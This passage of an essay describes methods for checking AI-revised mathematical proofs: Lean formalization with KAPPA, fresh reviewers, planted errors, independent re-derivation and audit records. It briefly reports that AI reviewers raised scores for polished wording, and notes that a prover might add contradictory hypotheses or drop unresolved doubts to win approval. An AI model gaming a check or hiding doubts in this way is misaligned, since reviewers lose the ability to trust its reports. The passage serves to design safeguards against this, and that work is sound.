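The procedure isn't perfect. In the test paper about ρ, KAPPA redid two results that needed only a mechanical check. The revised file no longer contained two definitions that only the faulty proof had used, and KAPPA treated this as a changed statement. A later version fixes the problem. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo paper, a theorem was left unfinished because the software's translation contained a condition that wasn't in the paper. She and Wang chose papers whose corrections they knew, and ran each check once. Their figures are a fair guide to what a recheck costs, but three papers are too few to show how often a recheck goes wrong.

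Dependencies are also harder to find in prose than in Lean. A paper may use a lemma without citing it, or repeat its argument in another section with different variable names, so it is worth searching for other uses of the same idea even when the list of citations looks complete.

### A reader who hasn't followed the exchange

The next test is to show the revised proof to a reviewer who has not seen the earlier exchange. A reviewer who had followed the exchange and was waiting for a sentence about n might accept the firmer assertion, but a new reader would ask why it is true.

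The weakness of relying on a new reader is that they may respond to better writing. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review of machine-learning papers. AI reviewers scored papers out of 10, and another AI system revised the papers that scored below 6. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for AI-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for human-written ones.

Human judges then compared 22 of the AI-written papers with their revisions, one objection at a time. They set aside 56 objections that no change to the text could resolve, such as those that would need new experiments. They found that 81 of the remaining 174 objections (47%) had led to an improvement, though an improved passage may still be wrong. The AI reviewers had nevertheless accepted all 22 papers by the end of the second revision.

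Li and colleagues take the 81 improvements as support for the higher scores, but another of their experiments suggests that the scores may partly reflect better wording. When an AI system polished the wording of 40% of the text in human-written papers while preserving the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That increase equals most of the gain from revision, although the two experiments used different sets of papers. Machine-learning papers aren't proofs, and the models date from 2025, but the result is a good reason to judge a revision by whether it answers each objection and to give little weight to a higher overall score.

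Doing both in sequence is probably best. The fresh reviewer first reads the proof without the earlier comments and reports any faults, then receives the old objections and has to point to the sentence that answers each one.

### Planting an error to test the reviewer

A report of no errors in a revised proof means little if the reviewer tends to miss the kind of error the original contained. An experimenter can test for this by inserting known errors into some copies of correct proofs and checking which errors the reviewer finds. The inserted errors should resemble the original one. For the pointwise-limit proof, the experimenter could take the open correction and move the choice of n after the choice of y. A reviewer that passes this copy can't be trusted much to check what n depends on. The experimenter can use the unaltered copies to count false objections.

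Planted errors give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer misses. If a reviewer misses 6 of 20 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Suppose the same reviewer also finds seven real errors in those papers. If it found 70% of the real errors too, there are about ten in all and three are still hidden. This estimate is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, which is often not the case.

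Planted errors also vary a lot in kind. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades the errors it inserts into scientific papers by subtlety. One subtle error changes the symbol f to F in a single equation, and a more obvious one refers the reader to the wrong figure. Such changes test close reading, but a reviewer could find all of them and still accept an invalid inference.

She and Wang's tests show that planted errors can easily make a reviewer look better than it is. They wrote four short papers with known faults and recorded the correct verdicts beforehand. KAPPA's verdict was correct or acceptable for 17 of 19 results, but the same model found the planted errors without KAPPA's procedure, and even without Lean. Differences appeared only on the published papers. On the longest, KAPPA classified all 12 results correctly, compared with nine for the model with Lean and ten for the model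 without it.

Errors planted in the same proof aren't independent, because a reviewer that understands the proof will probably find several of them. Statisticians correct for this clustering. If four proofs contain ten errors each, and the correlation between outcomes within a proof is 0.3, the 40 errors give about as much information as 11 independent ones (40 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3). *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that its own result from planted defects did not hold after this correction.

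Whoever plants an error must also keep the altered copy apart from the working draft. Otherwise another agent might cite it.

### Deriving the repaired lemma again

If the repaired lemma is very important, a person or AI system that hasn't seen the revision, and so won't copy its mistakes, can try to prove the lemma from the statement alone. This also catches the silent assumption, as long as the second prover receives the theorem as readers will see it, without the first line of the proof. A competent prover given the claim about pointwise limits should find a counterexample.

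If a second attempt to prove the lemma succeeds, the lemma is probably true, but the first proof could still contain an error, since the second may differ from it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the lemma may just be hard to prove.

A formal proof has the same limitation, as the mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code showed. KAPPA addresses this by turning each step of the written proof into a separate Lean task and making the prover follow the paper's own argument. If the paper's justification for a step doesn't work, the prover must leave that step as a gap, even if it could prove the result another way. Results that the paper only cites become named hypotheses, which the final report lists for a person to check. For a revised proof, this is much more informative than learning that Lean accepts some proof of the theorem.

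One of She and Wang's examples also shows a problem that Lean can't detect. A theorem in probability needed a random process called the Brownian bridge, which was missing from the version of Lean's library they used. KAPPA defined the process by its properties and proved the theorem for anything that has them. If nothing had those properties, the theorem would be vacuously true, so KAPPA's report flags the existence of such a process for a person to confirm. Any hypothesis that a prover adds during revision raises the same question of whether anything satisfies it. The open correction passes this check, because constant functions converge uniformly, but a prover could add conditions that contradict each other and then prove any statement from them.

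A first check with KAPPA took one to three hours and cost $10 to $65, so for many papers it is cheaper than a day of an expert's time. It works only where Lean's library covers the subject. For other papers, a reviewer can formalize the repaired lemma alone or have someone write out its proof in full.

### The record a loop should leave

Most of these tests need information that the final proof doesn't contain. A reader can't compare the old statement with the new one if the old one is gone, or rerun a counterexample that nobody wrote down. The loop should therefore keep each version of the theorem, every objection, the change that answered it, the source of each important idea, and any doubts that remain.

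For the open correction, one entry could look like this, if a human reviewer had supplied the counterexample and the prover had thought of the new condition:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old claim | Pointwise limits of continuous functions on [0,1] are continuous |
| Objection | n depends on y; the powers xⁿ are a counterexample |
| Change | The theorem now assumes uniform convergence |
| Who supplied the ideas | Human reviewer: xⁿ. Prover: the new condition and proof |
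| Checks | New statement compared with the old; xⁿ fails the new hypothesis |
| Open doubt | A later section applies the old claim to a series that may not converge uniformly |

Feng and colleagues, who developed Aletheia, have proposed *human-AI interaction cards*, which disclose how people and an AI system worked together on a result. For a revised proof, a card is most useful if it records each round of the exchange. The sentence "an AI system wrote the proof and a mathematician reviewed it" would fit both a proof that the mathematician merely approved and Lackenby's theorem, where he supplied the missing step. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) sorts the use of AI in research into five levels, from full human control to high autonomy. These levels are convenient for labeling a project, but a single proof can pass through several of them between its first and last drafts.

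The source of an idea can matter to people who had no part in writing or revising the proof. Liu reports that when OpenAI released its ten results in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. Notes on where each idea entered the proof would help settle such a dispute, although a model may be unable to identify the source of an idea it learned in training.

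Withdrawn objections also belong in the record. After Sienicki and Sienicki traced a supposed error to the missing overbar, they warned that any account still listing it as confirmed is out of date. If they had deleted the objection, the next reviewer to read the damaged text might have raised it again. *We Fixed the Scorer First* keeps a dated log of its retracted claims and the reason for each. One entry corrects a count of "18 of 24" that no division of the data produces. The working notes contained the same wrong number, so the study corrected those too.

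That example shows why a record shouldn't be trusted just because it is detailed. KAPPA has an independent AI agent compare each report with the underlying files before anyone receives it. In 14 first drafts, the agent found 9 to 25 problems per report, with an average of 16. Most were small, such as wrong line numbers. The serious ones included a suggested correction that no reviewer had made and evidence credited to the wrong agent. An AI-written account of who supplied which idea could contain similar errors, so the loop should save the original messages and files along with the summary.

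For First Proof's second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues published the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the systems' logs and the code for the academic teams' harnesses. Anyone who doubts a decision can check the text that the referees read. A record of a revision loop would also need to include every intermediate draft.

Unresolved doubts are the easiest part of a proof to lose in revision, because a prover that needs approval to finish has no reason to keep them. The paper on Kac's walk states which parts no human has rederived line by line, so a reader who wants to rely on an estimate from one of those parts knows to check it first.
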